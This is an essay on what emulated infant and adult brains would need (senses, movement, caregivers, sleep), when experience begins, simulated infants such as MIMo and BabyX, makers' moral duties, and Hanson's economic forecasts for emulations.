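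If they are right, the makers of an emulated infant could not safely spend its first week fixing the cameras. The infant would need patterned images in both eyes from the start, and the two images would have to agree. One broken camera might do more damage than a complete blackout. Unlike experimenters working with kittens, the makers could restore a state saved before the fault, but the infant would lose whatever it had lived through since that save.

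They might also try to keep the critical period open. Biologists have partly managed this in mice. Removing one receptor from certain cortical cells keeps an adult mouse's visual cortex as changeable as a young mouse's, and transplanting immature inhibitory cells into an adult opens a new period of plasticity about 34 days later. In software the change might take one line of code. But Gorzek and Trachtenberg think it is useful for the visual cortex to become fixed, because later learning builds on the basic features it has settled on. If those features kept changing, the infant might have to keep relearning everything that depended on them.

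### A body it can move

Seeing may not be enough if the infant's own movements don't change what it sees. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both received much the same visual stimulation. After eight weeks, the experimenters placed the kittens on a glass surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparent cliff on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the cliff, while the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

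In a later experiment, each kitten saw through one eye while walking and through the other while being carried. The kittens passed the test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move could not explain the failures.

The carousel result has been hard to repeat, though, and a 1988 study by Richard Walk and colleagues suggests another explanation. They gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, although neither could walk around. Perhaps the kittens in the original experiment failed because riding in a basket bored them and they stopped paying attention.

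That weakens the claim that an emulated infant must move itself to see properly. There is still a good practical case for giving the infant a body it controls, because babies find the effects of their own movements interesting and some skills involve movement by definition. Hein and Held found that kittens raised without sight of their own paws stretched them towards a surface but could not guide them accurately. An infant that received years of excellent video but had no limbs would probably have similar gaps, even if it could judge distances.

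### A caregiver who stays

The best evidence about care comes from a randomised trial in Romania, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. It began in 2001 with 136 abandoned children, aged 6 to 31 months, in Bucharest's six institutions for young children. The researchers assigned 68 to foster families and 68 to care as usual. The city had almost no foster care at the time, so they recruited and trained 56 foster families.

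Institutions like these typically kept children alive but gave them little else. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes too few caregivers, rigid schedules, long stretches alone and very little engagement. *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reports that children who stayed in institutions had markedly lower cognitive scores at four and a half than those who moved to families.

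*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined 7,088 measurements taken up to the age of 18. On average, children assigned to foster care had IQ scores 0.39 standard deviations higher than children assigned to care as usual. Their symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks or accepts comfort from anyone, were 0.61 standard deviations lower. Foster care made no clear difference to symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. These figures probably understate how much families helped the children. By 18, all but 13 of those assigned to care as usual had also moved to families, so the comparison was then mostly between children who joined a family early and children who joined one later.

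The foster children also grew bigger. This finding shows the limits of the analogy, because an emulated infant's makers choose its body size. Neglect will slow its growth only if they model the hormones involved. The effects on attachment and intelligence are more likely to carry over, since they presumably depend on how the brain changes with experience.

Timing mattered here too, but less strictly than for kittens' eyes. In *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) report that language recovered best in children placed with a family by 15 months, and that attachment security and IQ at four and a half were higher in those placed by 24 months. Several of these differences had disappeared by ages 8 to 12. Nelson and his colleagues therefore think most of these windows are sensitive periods, after which recovery is harder but still possible, rather than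 strict critical periods. A study of 165 Romanian children adopted in Britain found an earlier threshold, since nearly all those with lasting problems typical of deprivation had been adopted after the age of six months. But those children were not randomly assigned to an adoption age, so the ones adopted early may have differed in other ways.

By their late teens, 37 of 65 foster children had left their original foster family. Those who had stayed had better cognitive and physical scores and fewer psychiatric symptoms, although the two groups had not differed in this way earlier in childhood. Losing a family may have caused these differences, or foster families may have found it harder to keep children who had more problems.

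The trial cannot show which part of family care helped the children, because those in foster care got more stimulation, more attention, less competition for that attention and a committed adult all at once. Animal experiments separate some of these factors. Myron Hofer found that a mother rat's milk, warmth, smell and movements each regulate her pups' bodies. Infant bonnet macaques were more emotional when their mothers' food supply was unpredictable, so reliability seems to matter as well as quantity. Harry Harlow's isolated monkeys recovered a good deal after spending time with younger monkeys, which suggests that some of the help can come from others besides a parent. An emulated infant would not need milk, but it would still need somebody who reliably responded to it.

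Human carers would find it difficult to respond promptly to an emulated infant that runs much faster than they do. For an infant running at ten times normal speed, a human carer's two-second hesitation lasts twenty seconds. Unless the carers can run just as fast, an emulated infant should probably grow up at about human speed.

A laboratory could learn more precisely what such infants need by running two copies of one infant and giving only one of them a caregiver. This experiment would be better controlled than the Bucharest trial but much harder to defend, because the laboratory would be deliberately creating a neglected child. The Bucharest researchers studied children who were already in institutions and kept none there for the study.

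### What a scanned adult would still need

A brain scanned in adulthood has already gone through this development. Closing one eye of an adult cat for over a year has little effect on its cortex, so a faulty virtual eye would probably not ruin an adult emulation's sight permanently, though it could still make the emulation miserable.

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Canada paid students to lie on a bed and do nothing. The students wore gloves, cardboard cuffs and translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes. Few lasted more than two or three days. They found it hard to think, and many began to see patterns or whole scenes. Yet plenty of people pay for an hour in a dark flotation tank and come out relaxed. This suggests that duration matters, and so does being able to leave, which an emulation could not do if its operators kept it running without input.

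People seem to need company in much the same way they need food. Livia Tomova and colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours alone and, on another day, ten hours without food. After the isolation, a part of the midbrain involved in craving responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to pictures of food after the fast. Prisoners in solitary confinement report anxiety, hallucinations and thoughts of suicide, though many had psychiatric problems beforehand. An emulation that reproduced the human midbrain would presumably crave company too.

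The case for sleep is less certain. Rats kept awake die within about a month, and people become confused long before that. Some of the harm may come from effects on the body, which an emulation would not have. But Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that learning strengthens synapses during waking hours and that sleep scales them back down before the brain becomes saturated. If they are right, any emulation that learns as a brain does would need sleep or a substitute for it. Its operators might pause it and apply the scaling directly, so that it never felt tired, but nobody knows what calculation that would require.

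Signals from inside the body can matter even when the body is missing. Robert Banzett and colleagues completely paralysed healthy volunteers, ventilated them by machine and raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. The volunteers felt a severe hunger for air, although they could not move their breathing muscles. An emulation has no blood, but if its brain model includes the cells that detect carbon dioxide, the simulation has to supply a carbon dioxide level for them. A wrong level could make the emulation feel that it was suffocating, and it would have no lungs that anyone could check.

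Adults can adapt to losing some signals. At 19, Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and position below the neck after an infection. He taught himself to move again by watching his limbs, which took many months and constant concentration. Adapting to smaller mismatches takes less effort. Held and his colleagues had adults look through prisms that shifted everything to one side. People who moved their own hands or walked about soon corrected for the shift. People in a wheelchair didn't, even when they controlled it themselves. Other laboratories found that people could adapt without moving, so movement may help without being necessary. A new emulation with a slightly misaligned virtual body would have a good chance of adapting.

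This kind of learning continues for life. According to Gorzek and Trachtenberg, the connections that carry sensation into the cortex become fixed, while those within the cortex stay changeable. What adults can learn depends on what became fixed early in life. Someone can learn a new language at fifty, for example, but never hear the difference between two of its sounds. An emulation of an adult would have the same kind of limits. Anyone forecasting emulated lives has to guess whether it could keep learning for centuries.

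### Which needs could its makers remove?

The easiest needs to remove are bodily needs that reach the brain only as signals. An emulation can't starve, so its body simulator could always signal a full stomach. That would remove hunger, but probably also most of the pleasure of eating. Cold, thirst and breathlessness are better candidates for removal, because few people would miss them.

Loneliness and boredom arise in the brain's own circuits, so removing them from a scanned adult would mean editing the person. A woman who no longer minded being alone might also stop caring about her friends.

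Removing an infant's need for a caregiver could harm it, even though it has no friendships to lose. Babies learn to talk, to calm down and to trust people largely through those they are attached to. An infant without this need might never cry for a caregiver, and might never learn what a caregiver teaches. Removing the need would make sense only if the makers had found another way for the infant to learn these things, and nobody has found one.

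### When experience begins

Whether a very young emulation needs protection from pain depends on when experience starts, and researchers haven't agreed on when it starts in humans. Many think pain requires working connections between the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, and the cortex. These form from about the 24th week of pregnancy. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in Britain concluded in 2022 that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann argued in 2020 that a simple, unreflective pain might be possible from 12 weeks, perhaps through a temporary layer of cells beneath the developing cortex.

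Starting from a newborn's brain avoids that dispute, but the emulation could still feel pain. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed newborns could not feel much. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a small randomised trial in premature babies having heart surgery. Babies who didn't get a strong painkiller had much larger stress responses and more complications. A stress response doesn't prove that a baby feels pain, but doctors had assumed without good evidence that newborns felt little or none.

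When adults consciously see a picture, their brains produce a late, sustained electrical response that is absent when the picture appears too briefly for them to see it consciously. Sid Kouider and colleagues found a similar response in babies of 12 and 15 months, and a weaker, slower one at five months. A supporter of global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness requires widespread brain activity, could treat this as a sign that consciousness develops during the first year. Someone who rejects that requirement would conclude only that the babies were getting faster at using what they saw.

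A brain grown in software from a fetal starting point would pass through all of these stages, and could do so quickly. At 100 times normal speed, the sixteen weeks between the two proposed dates for the onset of pain would take just over a day.

### The precautionary argument about brain organoids

Biologists already face a version of this problem with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) describes them as pea-sized at most, with no blood vessels of their own and usually no senses. Their electrical activity neither starts with a sensation nor produces movement.

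Whether organoids can be conscious depends on the theory of consciousness. Under integrated information theory, even today's organoids could be slightly conscious. Under enactive theories, which hold that experience requires a body skilfully engaged with its surroundings, an organoid in a dish cannot be conscious, however complex it becomes. Under theories that tie consciousness to representing the world, it depends on how far the tissue has developed.

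Niikawa and colleagues don't expect anyone to settle this soon, so they propose a rule. If theorists disagree about whether something is conscious, and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good, people should assume that it is conscious. Only the interests of the thing itself count when applying the rule. Harm to others, such as patients who would have benefited from the research, may then be a reason to set the rule aside.

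The same precautionary rule would cover an emulated fetal brain, since the rule requires only some serious disagreement and there is plenty about both emulations and organoids. Theories differ on which has the stronger case. Under integrated information theory, the organoid does, and a program on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness. Biological naturalists also have more reason to worry about living human tissue. An enactivist might take an emulation with a responsive virtual body more seriously than an organoid without a body, unless the body has to be alive. On accounts that give weight to potential, the emulation has the stronger claim, because it might grow into a person and today's organoids will not.

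That is also the rule's weakness. Integrated information theory may allow a trace of consciousness even in a photodiode, a simple light sensor, so on a loose reading the rule protects nearly everything. Niikawa and colleagues reduce this problem by asking what kinds of experience a thing could have if it were conscious, and especially whether any of them could feel good or bad. A photodiode presumably could not suffer even if it were conscious, so assuming that it is conscious would change little about how people should treat it.

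This second question is easier to investigate in an emulation than in a fetus or an organoid, because its operators can record every simulated cell. They could see when signals of injury first reached the model's cortex, or the temporary layer beneath it, and to be careful they could stop sending such signals before then. They could not learn from the recordings whether anything hurt, so they would still have to choose between the 12-week and the 28-week view. Adopting the earlier date would be easy if it only required them to avoid simulating injuries.

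## Simulated infants and proposals for raising digital minds

The idea of raising a digital mind, instead of building it complete, goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it into an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, the programming would be fairly easy, and the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

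Much of the brain's mechanism is in place before learning begins, which weakens Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. Even kittens that have never seen shapes have working connections from both eyes to the visual cortex. The makers of an emulated infant would copy this mechanism instead of having to write it.

Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He added that these definitions don't require the machine to have feelings. A simple program could learn this way without them, but a punishment that worked on an emulated human brain would probably work by hurting or frightening it.

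He also thought the machine could do without legs and perhaps without eyes. kube-dojo's *The Imitation Game* recounts that he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but became highly educated because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller could see and hear until an illness at nineteen months, and she never lost her sense of touch or her ability to move freely. Her case doesn't show that a mind could develop normally with no body from the start.

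### A virtual body for an infant

Developmental robotics, the field that builds machines to learn as infants do, gives the body a much larger role than Turing did. One of its tools is MIMo, short for Multi-Modal Infant Model, a virtual baby in a physics simulator that can run faster than real time. It originally had the body of an 18-month-old. López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, gave it a body that can be any age from birth to 24 months. Each measurement of the body follows a curve:

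size = a × log(age + b) + c

Age is in months, and the team chose a, b and c for each measurement to fit data from real children. The weight and strength of each body part then depend on its volume.

MIMo senses the positions of its joints, the movement of its head and touches anywhere on its skin, and it has a camera in each eye. Young babies see only coarse patterns, so the program blurs the images according to age. It can also delay MIMo's sensory signals, as real nerves do. The team used rewards to train MIMo to touch a target with its right hand, with no delay, a 50-millisecond delay or a 200-millisecond delay. It learned in all three cases, but more slowly with longer delays. At 200 milliseconds its hand moved unsteadily, a little like that of a person with ataxia, a disorder of coordination.

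People are thought to avoid this because the cerebellum predicts the results of a movement before sensory feedback arrives. MIMo has no equivalent. An emulated infant would have a cerebellum, but the cerebellum would presumably adapt to the delays in the infant's virtual body, so upgrading that body later might make the child clumsy.

Experimenters set the age of MIMo's body at the start of each experiment, so no single learner grows up in it. MIMo learned to reach using a standard training algorithm that doesn't model a brain. It could lift its head at a younger age than real babies do, but only because the experimenters ran the right motors at full power.

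More recent work tries to give MIMo realistic experiences. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) gives MIMo the body of a 1-, 3-, 6- or 9-month-old to study how babies roll from back to front. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) copies the recorded movements of real babies into MIMo to estimate what those babies saw and felt. Such recordings could give an emulated infant plausible sensations, but the infant would not be causing them, like the kitten that rode in the basket.

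MIMo also had no caregiver until Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added a virtual woman. They recorded an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll in eight scenes of up to 40 seconds, then made the virtual woman repeat her movements with MIMo in her arms. The program records whether each touch on MIMo's skin comes from the caregiver, MIMo itself or something else. They checked the simulated touches by covering the actor's upper body in paint and seeing where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulation detected most of the places she had touched but missed contact with the head.

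This simulation could help researchers estimate how much touch a baby gets. But the woman repeats the same movements regardless of the infant, who does nothing, so it doesn't yet provide the responsive care that a growing brain seems to need.

MIMo cannot feel pain, though López and colleagues say that work on nociception, the sensing of harmful stimuli, is under way. In MIMo, a pain sensor would just produce another stream of numbers. The same sensor might make an emulated infant suffer, so a team that used MIMo's body for an emulation would have to check which sensors the body includes.

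### BabyX

BabyX is a simulated 18-month-old that combines a lifelike virtual face and body with a simplified model of a brain. The company Soul Machines built it to study how infants learn and to improve the on-screen characters it sells. BabyX receives video and audio of its user through a camera and microphone, can interact with objects in its virtual surroundings, and can learn words and actions.

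Six circuits produce BabyX's basic emotions: interest, joy, fear, anger, distress and startle. They imitate circuits deep in the mammalian brain that link a stimulus directly to a response. Speech in a certain tone, for instance, activates the interest circuit, which makes BabyX smile. The circuits also change the levels of eight simulated chemicals. Fear and anger release cortisol, which speeds up BabyX's heart and breathing, and norepinephrine, which makes its movements jerky. Interest and joy release dopamine, which affects which actions it learns to repeat. Because the circuits inhibit one another, a gradual change in these levels can suddenly switch its behaviour from fear to anger.

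BabyX's more complicated emotions combine a basic one with something else in the model. Sulking combines anger with a tendency to hold back from acting, and confusion combines distress with low confidence about what will happen next. BabyX predicts what will happen using its episodic memory, which stores sequences of events and gives more weight to surprising or emotional ones. If an event has often led to something frightening, BabyX can become afraid before the frightening part happens. It uses the same memory to choose actions likely to turn out well. It can also search for the object most strongly linked to its current emotion and report the result in a sentence such as "I like dogs".

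BabyX's makers based their definition of mistreatment on how real babies are treated. They define it as deliberate meanness without the kind of justification that can make it acceptable to upset a real baby. For example, babies get frustrated when they learn by trial and error, and a parent sometimes has to tell a baby off or let it fail at something safe. Some approved experiments also cause slight distress. In one, a parent briefly looks at a baby without reacting, and the researchers stop early if the baby gets too upset. Under this definition, a user may speak crossly to BabyX to stop it from doing something, but speaking crossly repeatedly would usually count as mistreatment.

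This defence of distress assumes that the learner will benefit. A child who keeps knocking over a tower of blocks eventually learns to stack them and can use the skill for years. BabyX models a single age, so if it could suffer, its frustration would mainly benefit researchers and customers. The defence would apply better to an emulated infant that was going to grow up, but hardly at all if its operators restored the same saved state every evening.

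The makers were more worried about users than about BabyX itself. Someone who got used to being cruel to a lifelike baby might become crueller to real ones. Researchers disagree about whether aggression in violent video games carries over into ordinary life, but some studies find that it carries over more when a game is realistic and immersive, and BabyX is both. A user who had recently lost a baby might also become attached to something that could not return the affection. On the other hand, medical students could use BabyX to practise treating a baby in pain.

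The makers considered limiting what users could do, for example by letting them stroke only BabyX's upper arm, or ending a session at the first sign of mistreatment. As of 2021 they had instead restricted access to the developers and to participants in closely supervised, ethically approved experiments. They also recommended having a company ethics committee review from time to time whether BabyX had any moral status.

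### Is behaviour enough?

Danaher argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that such a committee could go by behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, he thinks people should give it the same status. His reason for this view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that nobody can observe another being's feelings, so people have to infer them from what it does. If yelping and recoiling are good enough evidence that a dog feels pain, they should be good enough evidence that a robot does. The view doesn't imply that pain is just a way of behaving.

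Danaher answers the worry about fakes by proposing that we keep watching. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg, you can't conclude that he is lying if he goes on limping everywhere for weeks, but you can if you see him sprinting the next day.

BabyX's makers reply by comparing it with one of their own products, an on-screen adult called a Digital Person. The simplest version follows hand-written rules, such as "if user is happy, be happy". Users often worry that they have hurt its feelings, so it passes Danaher's test about as well as BabyX does, at least with some people. But BabyX has basic forms of goals, learning, and a model of its own body and emotions, and the simplest Digital Person has none of these. The makers conclude that people should look at the mechanism as well as the behaviour. They don't think BabyX has moral status yet, but they might one day place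 an improved version alongside a rat or a mouse.

A longer test would distinguish BabyX from the Digital Person, so this example does less damage to Danaher's view than it seems to. Suppose a user shows each of them a red ball ten times, and a frightening noise follows each time. BabyX should learn to fear the ball. The Digital Person will react to the eleventh showing as it did to the first, unless somebody has written a rule for this situation. Danaher could say that the Digital Person's behaviour reveals how it differs from BabyX.

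Danaher would find it harder to distinguish BabyX from a fake that passed every such test. Engineers might record BabyX for years and train a neural network to predict its next movement. The network could flinch at the right moments without containing anything that worked like BabyX's fear circuit, so it would be a simulation of BabyX. Danaher counts the workings of a brain as behaviour in a broad sense, which would let him tell the two apart, but he doubts that such workings make a critical moral difference. He points out that scientists know which brain activity goes with pain only because they have asked people what they feel or watched what they do.

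Scientists learned about the connection that way, but they can now use what they learned to correct their first impressions. An actor can scream convincingly about an arm that a doctor has numbed, and a paralysed patient may lie still while her brain responds strongly to a burn. In both cases, what happens inside the body is better evidence of pain than behaviour is. If an emulated infant's virtual face and voice didn't work yet, its carers would have to rely on its brain activity, as with the paralysed patient.

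In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), Jilles Smids objects that people infer pain from an animal's cries because pain is the best explanation of them, but if engineers designed a robot to cry, their design is a better explanation. The objection applies to BabyX as well as the Digital Person, since BabyX's makers also wanted it to cry. In answer to a similar argument, Danaher says that parents may one day choose their babies' genes, and that nobody should take a baby less seriously because somebody designed it. The objection largely doesn't apply to an emulated infant, because its crying would come from a copied brain and not from anyone's design. Its crying would be weaker evidence of pain, though, if engineers had adjusted the emulation until it cried properly.

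The makers' own test is also weak, because a programmer could add goals, learning and eight numbers named after chemicals to a cartoon character without giving anyone much reason to think it could suffer. Such features are convincing only if they work together roughly as they do in an animal, and BabyX's makers admit that their model is far simpler than a mouse's brain. Elamrani thinks today's attempts at artificial consciousness are most likely not conscious in the human sense.

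Danaher sees a strong case for generosity when a being's moral status is in doubt, since wrongly excluding a being that matters may be worse than including one that doesn't. But generosity can also lead to deaths. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a ship's passenger who rescues a cute robot that is pleading for help while a human stranger drowns. They recommend designing machines so that people's emotional reactions match the machines' real moral status. BabyX does not fit that advice well, because its lifelike face evokes more sympathy than its simple brain model justifies.

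### What creators would owe

If a digital mind matters morally, Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to keep running. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, the owner says it should be grateful for the time it has had.

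Some people defend eating humanely raised cattle on similar grounds, because the animals had good lives and would never have existed otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the robot is more like a child. They describe a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The couple say he had eight happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Their argument doesn't excuse the killing, because they took on responsibility for him by having him.

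On this view, the makers of a human-like mind must support it or give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life on its own. They must also avoid giving it features that would make it pointlessly miserable. Anyone who buys or adopts it takes on similar duties. Danaher suggests that makers may also have a duty of "procreative beneficence", a term that bioethicists use for choosing the child who can expect the best life. For a designed mind, this may not mean setting its default level of happiness as high as possible, because an infant made that way might never cry for help.

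Schwitzgebel and Garza consider whether a maker's duties to a new mind resemble those of an employer, a parent or a god. An employer's duties seem too weak in most cases. A parent's duties fit best when the mind depends on its maker and the maker shapes it as it grows. A god's duties fit best when the maker controls the mind's whole world and can alter its psychology or return it to an earlier saved state.

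They point out that the parental model does not fit a mind that has mature judgement from the start, such as an emulation of a scanned adult. A woman of fifty who wakes up as an emulation may need a great deal of help, but her operators have no right to decide when she goes to bed. An emulated infant, by contrast, would need a parent in the ordinary sense.

Comparing the operators to a god describes their power better, but the comparison includes no check on how they use it. Parents answer to courts and social workers, and sometimes to their own grown-up children. An operator who can erase a complaint from a child's memory would need closer supervision than any parent.

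Parents owe their own children more attention than they owe strangers, and they can give it because they have only a few children. A company that started 10,000 copies of an infant would owe each copy a parent's attention but could not provide it. If the parental model is right, a company may start only as many infants as its carers can look after, even if it has the computing power to run more.

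Makers also have duties to everyone else. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn against both creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Human parents seldom have to weigh these dangers against each other, since one badly raised child does not endanger the species. The makers of a powerful digital mind might have good reason to watch it, limit it or shape its motives in ways that would be wrong with a human child. But they could also use the possibility of danger as an excuse never to give up control of it.

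### When would a digital mind come of age?

Human children gain freedoms in stages, and most countries set an age at which they become adults. There seems to be no published framework for doing this with emulations or other digital minds. Turing suggested how to teach his machine but not when its education would end. BabyX's makers proposed reviewing its moral status but did not propose a way to give it more independence. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that makers should give a digital mind a fair chance on its own, but they don't explain how to tell when it is ready.

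One of the more detailed depictions of raising digital minds is Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which a company raises talking digital creatures in a daycare centre and plans to sell them as pets. The creatures sometimes disobey, and the staff can't tell how much of this comes from their artificial genes and how much from how they have been handled. The story isn't evidence, but a real team would probably have the same problem, since nobody would know what normal development looked like in such a mind.

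Any framework would first have to define age. Suppose an emulated infant runs at ten times human speed for a year. Its operators then take it back six months of its own time to repair a fault, let it live through those six months again, and pause it for five years. By the calendar it is just over six. It has lived through ten and a half years but remembers only ten. For most purposes the last figure seems best, because it measures the experience the child can still draw on. Under a law that used calendar age, this child would count as a six-year-old, and an infant that ran slowly would become a legal adult far too early.

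Even remembered age would be a poor guide for a designed mind, which might speak fluently on its first day without understanding what a promise is. A test of ability would suit it better. English law already lets a child under sixteen consent to some medical treatment if the child understands it well enough. A similar rule could let a digital mind choose its own activities and company early on, and make irreversible decisions, such as editing its own motives, later. Somebody other than its operators should do the testing, because an operator who profits from a dependent mind has a reason to find it immature.

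### An 18-year childhood in a week

Running speed could make all of these safeguards useless. At 1,000 times human speed, a whole childhood would be over in less than a week:

18 × 365.25 days ÷ 1,000 ≈ 6.6 days

The carers' ordinary delays would become very long for the child:

| What the carer does | Clock time | Time for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts as fast as an adult can | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
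| Hesitates before answering | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Takes a coffee break | 15 minutes | 10 days |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | 11 months |

This child's first two years, the window for attachment in the Romanian trial, would pass in about seventeen and a half hours of ordinary time. The child also couldn't hear somebody talking at normal speed, because a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would reach it as one vibration every five seconds. A carer could record messages for a computer to speed up, but recordings can't respond when a baby cries.

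Operators could help by pausing the child each time it needed a response, letting the carer act, and then playing the response at the child's own speed, so that the child would notice no delay. Suppose the child needs 1,000 responses a day and each takes the carer seven seconds. One of the child's days would then take just under two hours, nearly all of it spent on the carer's responses. A carer who worked eight hours every day, with the child paused the rest of the time, could raise it to age eighteen in about four and a half years.

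Those figures are invented, and two hours of contact a day may be far too little for a baby. If the child needed eight hours a day, one carer would again need eighteen years however fast the computer was, because speeding it up shortens only the time the child spends without a human.

The alternative is a carer who runs as fast as the child. A scripted carer might be no better than the virtual woman who holds MIMo. An emulated adult could respond properly, but would have to agree to spend eighteen years of their own life raising the child, while less than a week passed for their friends outside.

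## Forecasts of emulated lives: an economic model and expert surveys

The most detailed forecast of emulated lives, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), starts from the fact that someone has to pay for the computers an emulation runs on. Hanson imagines a world where emulations do most of the work, and he tries to predict what they would earn, how they would spend their time and what would happen to them once younger minds could do their jobs better.

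### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, that their owners can copy them and run them at many speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. In his model, engineers can make a few small adjustments, but they can't extract a musician's talent or merge two copies that have diverged. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) describes an emulation as a "big opaque black box" that an employer either uses or doesn't.

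This assumption lets him apply what social scientists know about people. His emulations remember being human, fall in love, argue and gossip. If engineers could rebuild minds freely, human psychology would be a poor guide to how those minds would behave.

He then applies standard economics, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation. He makes these assumptions because economists predict best under them, not to argue that there should be no regulation. He also skips the initial upheaval and describes the world after it has settled down. His wage forecast doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious, because employers pay for work, but if emulations aren't conscious, no one is living the lives he describes.

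### Why wages would fall

Today factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers. A worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500, so the shortage of workers limits growth and keeps wages up. Emulations would end that shortage, because factories could make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make other machines.

Hanson had already worked through the consequences in the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers an emulated contract lawyer:

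1. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with nothing.
2. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires a wage that covers some minimum standard of living.
3. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and still be glad to exist while repaying the loan.
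4. The copy needs no childhood or law school. It starts work at once, which adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly.
5. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until the wage reaches her minimum.
6. A lawyer with a lower minimum can then do the same and undercut her. As more people compete, the wage approaches the cost of running a copy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 lawyers each earn $100 an hour, and the wage halves whenever their number doubles. Running an emulation costs $5 an hour, and the first lawyer to be emulated will work for $10. Copying continues until there are 100,000 lawyers, at least 90,000 of them copies of her. If a rival emulation will work for $6, the number rises to about 167,000, and the first lawyer can no longer find work at a wage she would accept. Human lawyers who need $30 an hour for food and rent will have left the profession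 long before the wage falls this low.

Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough for all of this to happen. A family of copies could keep wages up by limiting its numbers, but only if no other family could do the job as well. Hanson therefore ties the fall in wages to the number of competitors. Once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

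In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson argues that machines initially make human workers more productive, so wages might rise at first and fall only when machines take over enough of the jobs. Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double every few weeks, but this growth would not keep wages up, because the number of workers could grow just as quickly. Humans would have to live on their investments.

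The emulations would lack free time more than comfort. One whose hourly wage was twice its hourly running cost would have to work half the hours it ran, or twelve hours in a 24-hour day, which is the working day Hanson suggests. If its wage were four times its running cost, it would have to work only six hours, and if the two were equal, it would have to work all 24. Beautiful virtual surroundings would be cheap, and Hanson says poor emulations need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

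### From training to short-lived copies

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would be of younger people, who learn better. There would be few children, because an employer can usually copy an adult and retrain it. The emulated infants discussed in the previous two sections would therefore be rare, but their upbringing would matter a great deal, because a million adult copies might share one childhood and any harm it did.

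Copying would also change how employers train the young. Suppose training takes 20 years and an employer makes a million copies of the graduate. That is about ten and a half minutes of running time for training per copy. The employer could train 100 emulations in different ways and copy only the best one, and the total would still be less than 18 hours per copy. So Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who are predictable. The 99 trainees who weren't chosen would have spent 20 years preparing for a career they didn't get.

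He expects productivity to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, depending on the job. Employers could save a worker at its peak and keep making copies from that state, so most emulations would be near that age, and ageing workers would compete with copies of their younger selves.

An emulation's simulated cells need not deteriorate, but Hanson thinks its mind would still age. He argues that as a brain adapts to one environment, it becomes less able to adapt to others, and that within a few subjective centuries it could not compete with younger minds. This fits the finding that some of the cortex's connections become fixed early in life. But nobody has lived long enough to test this prediction, and in older people the effects of long experience are hard to separate from those of cell deterioration. The claim that an emulation would have to retire after a few subjective centuries is therefore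 much less secure than the claim about wages.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. A worker makes a spur at the start of the working day, and it ends or retires once its task is done, often after only an hour. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. A worker who works eight to twelve hours a day has to run for all 24, while a spur needs no time off or sleep, which would account for a saving of about that size. But whatever a spur learns is lost, so spurs suit tasks that involve little learning.

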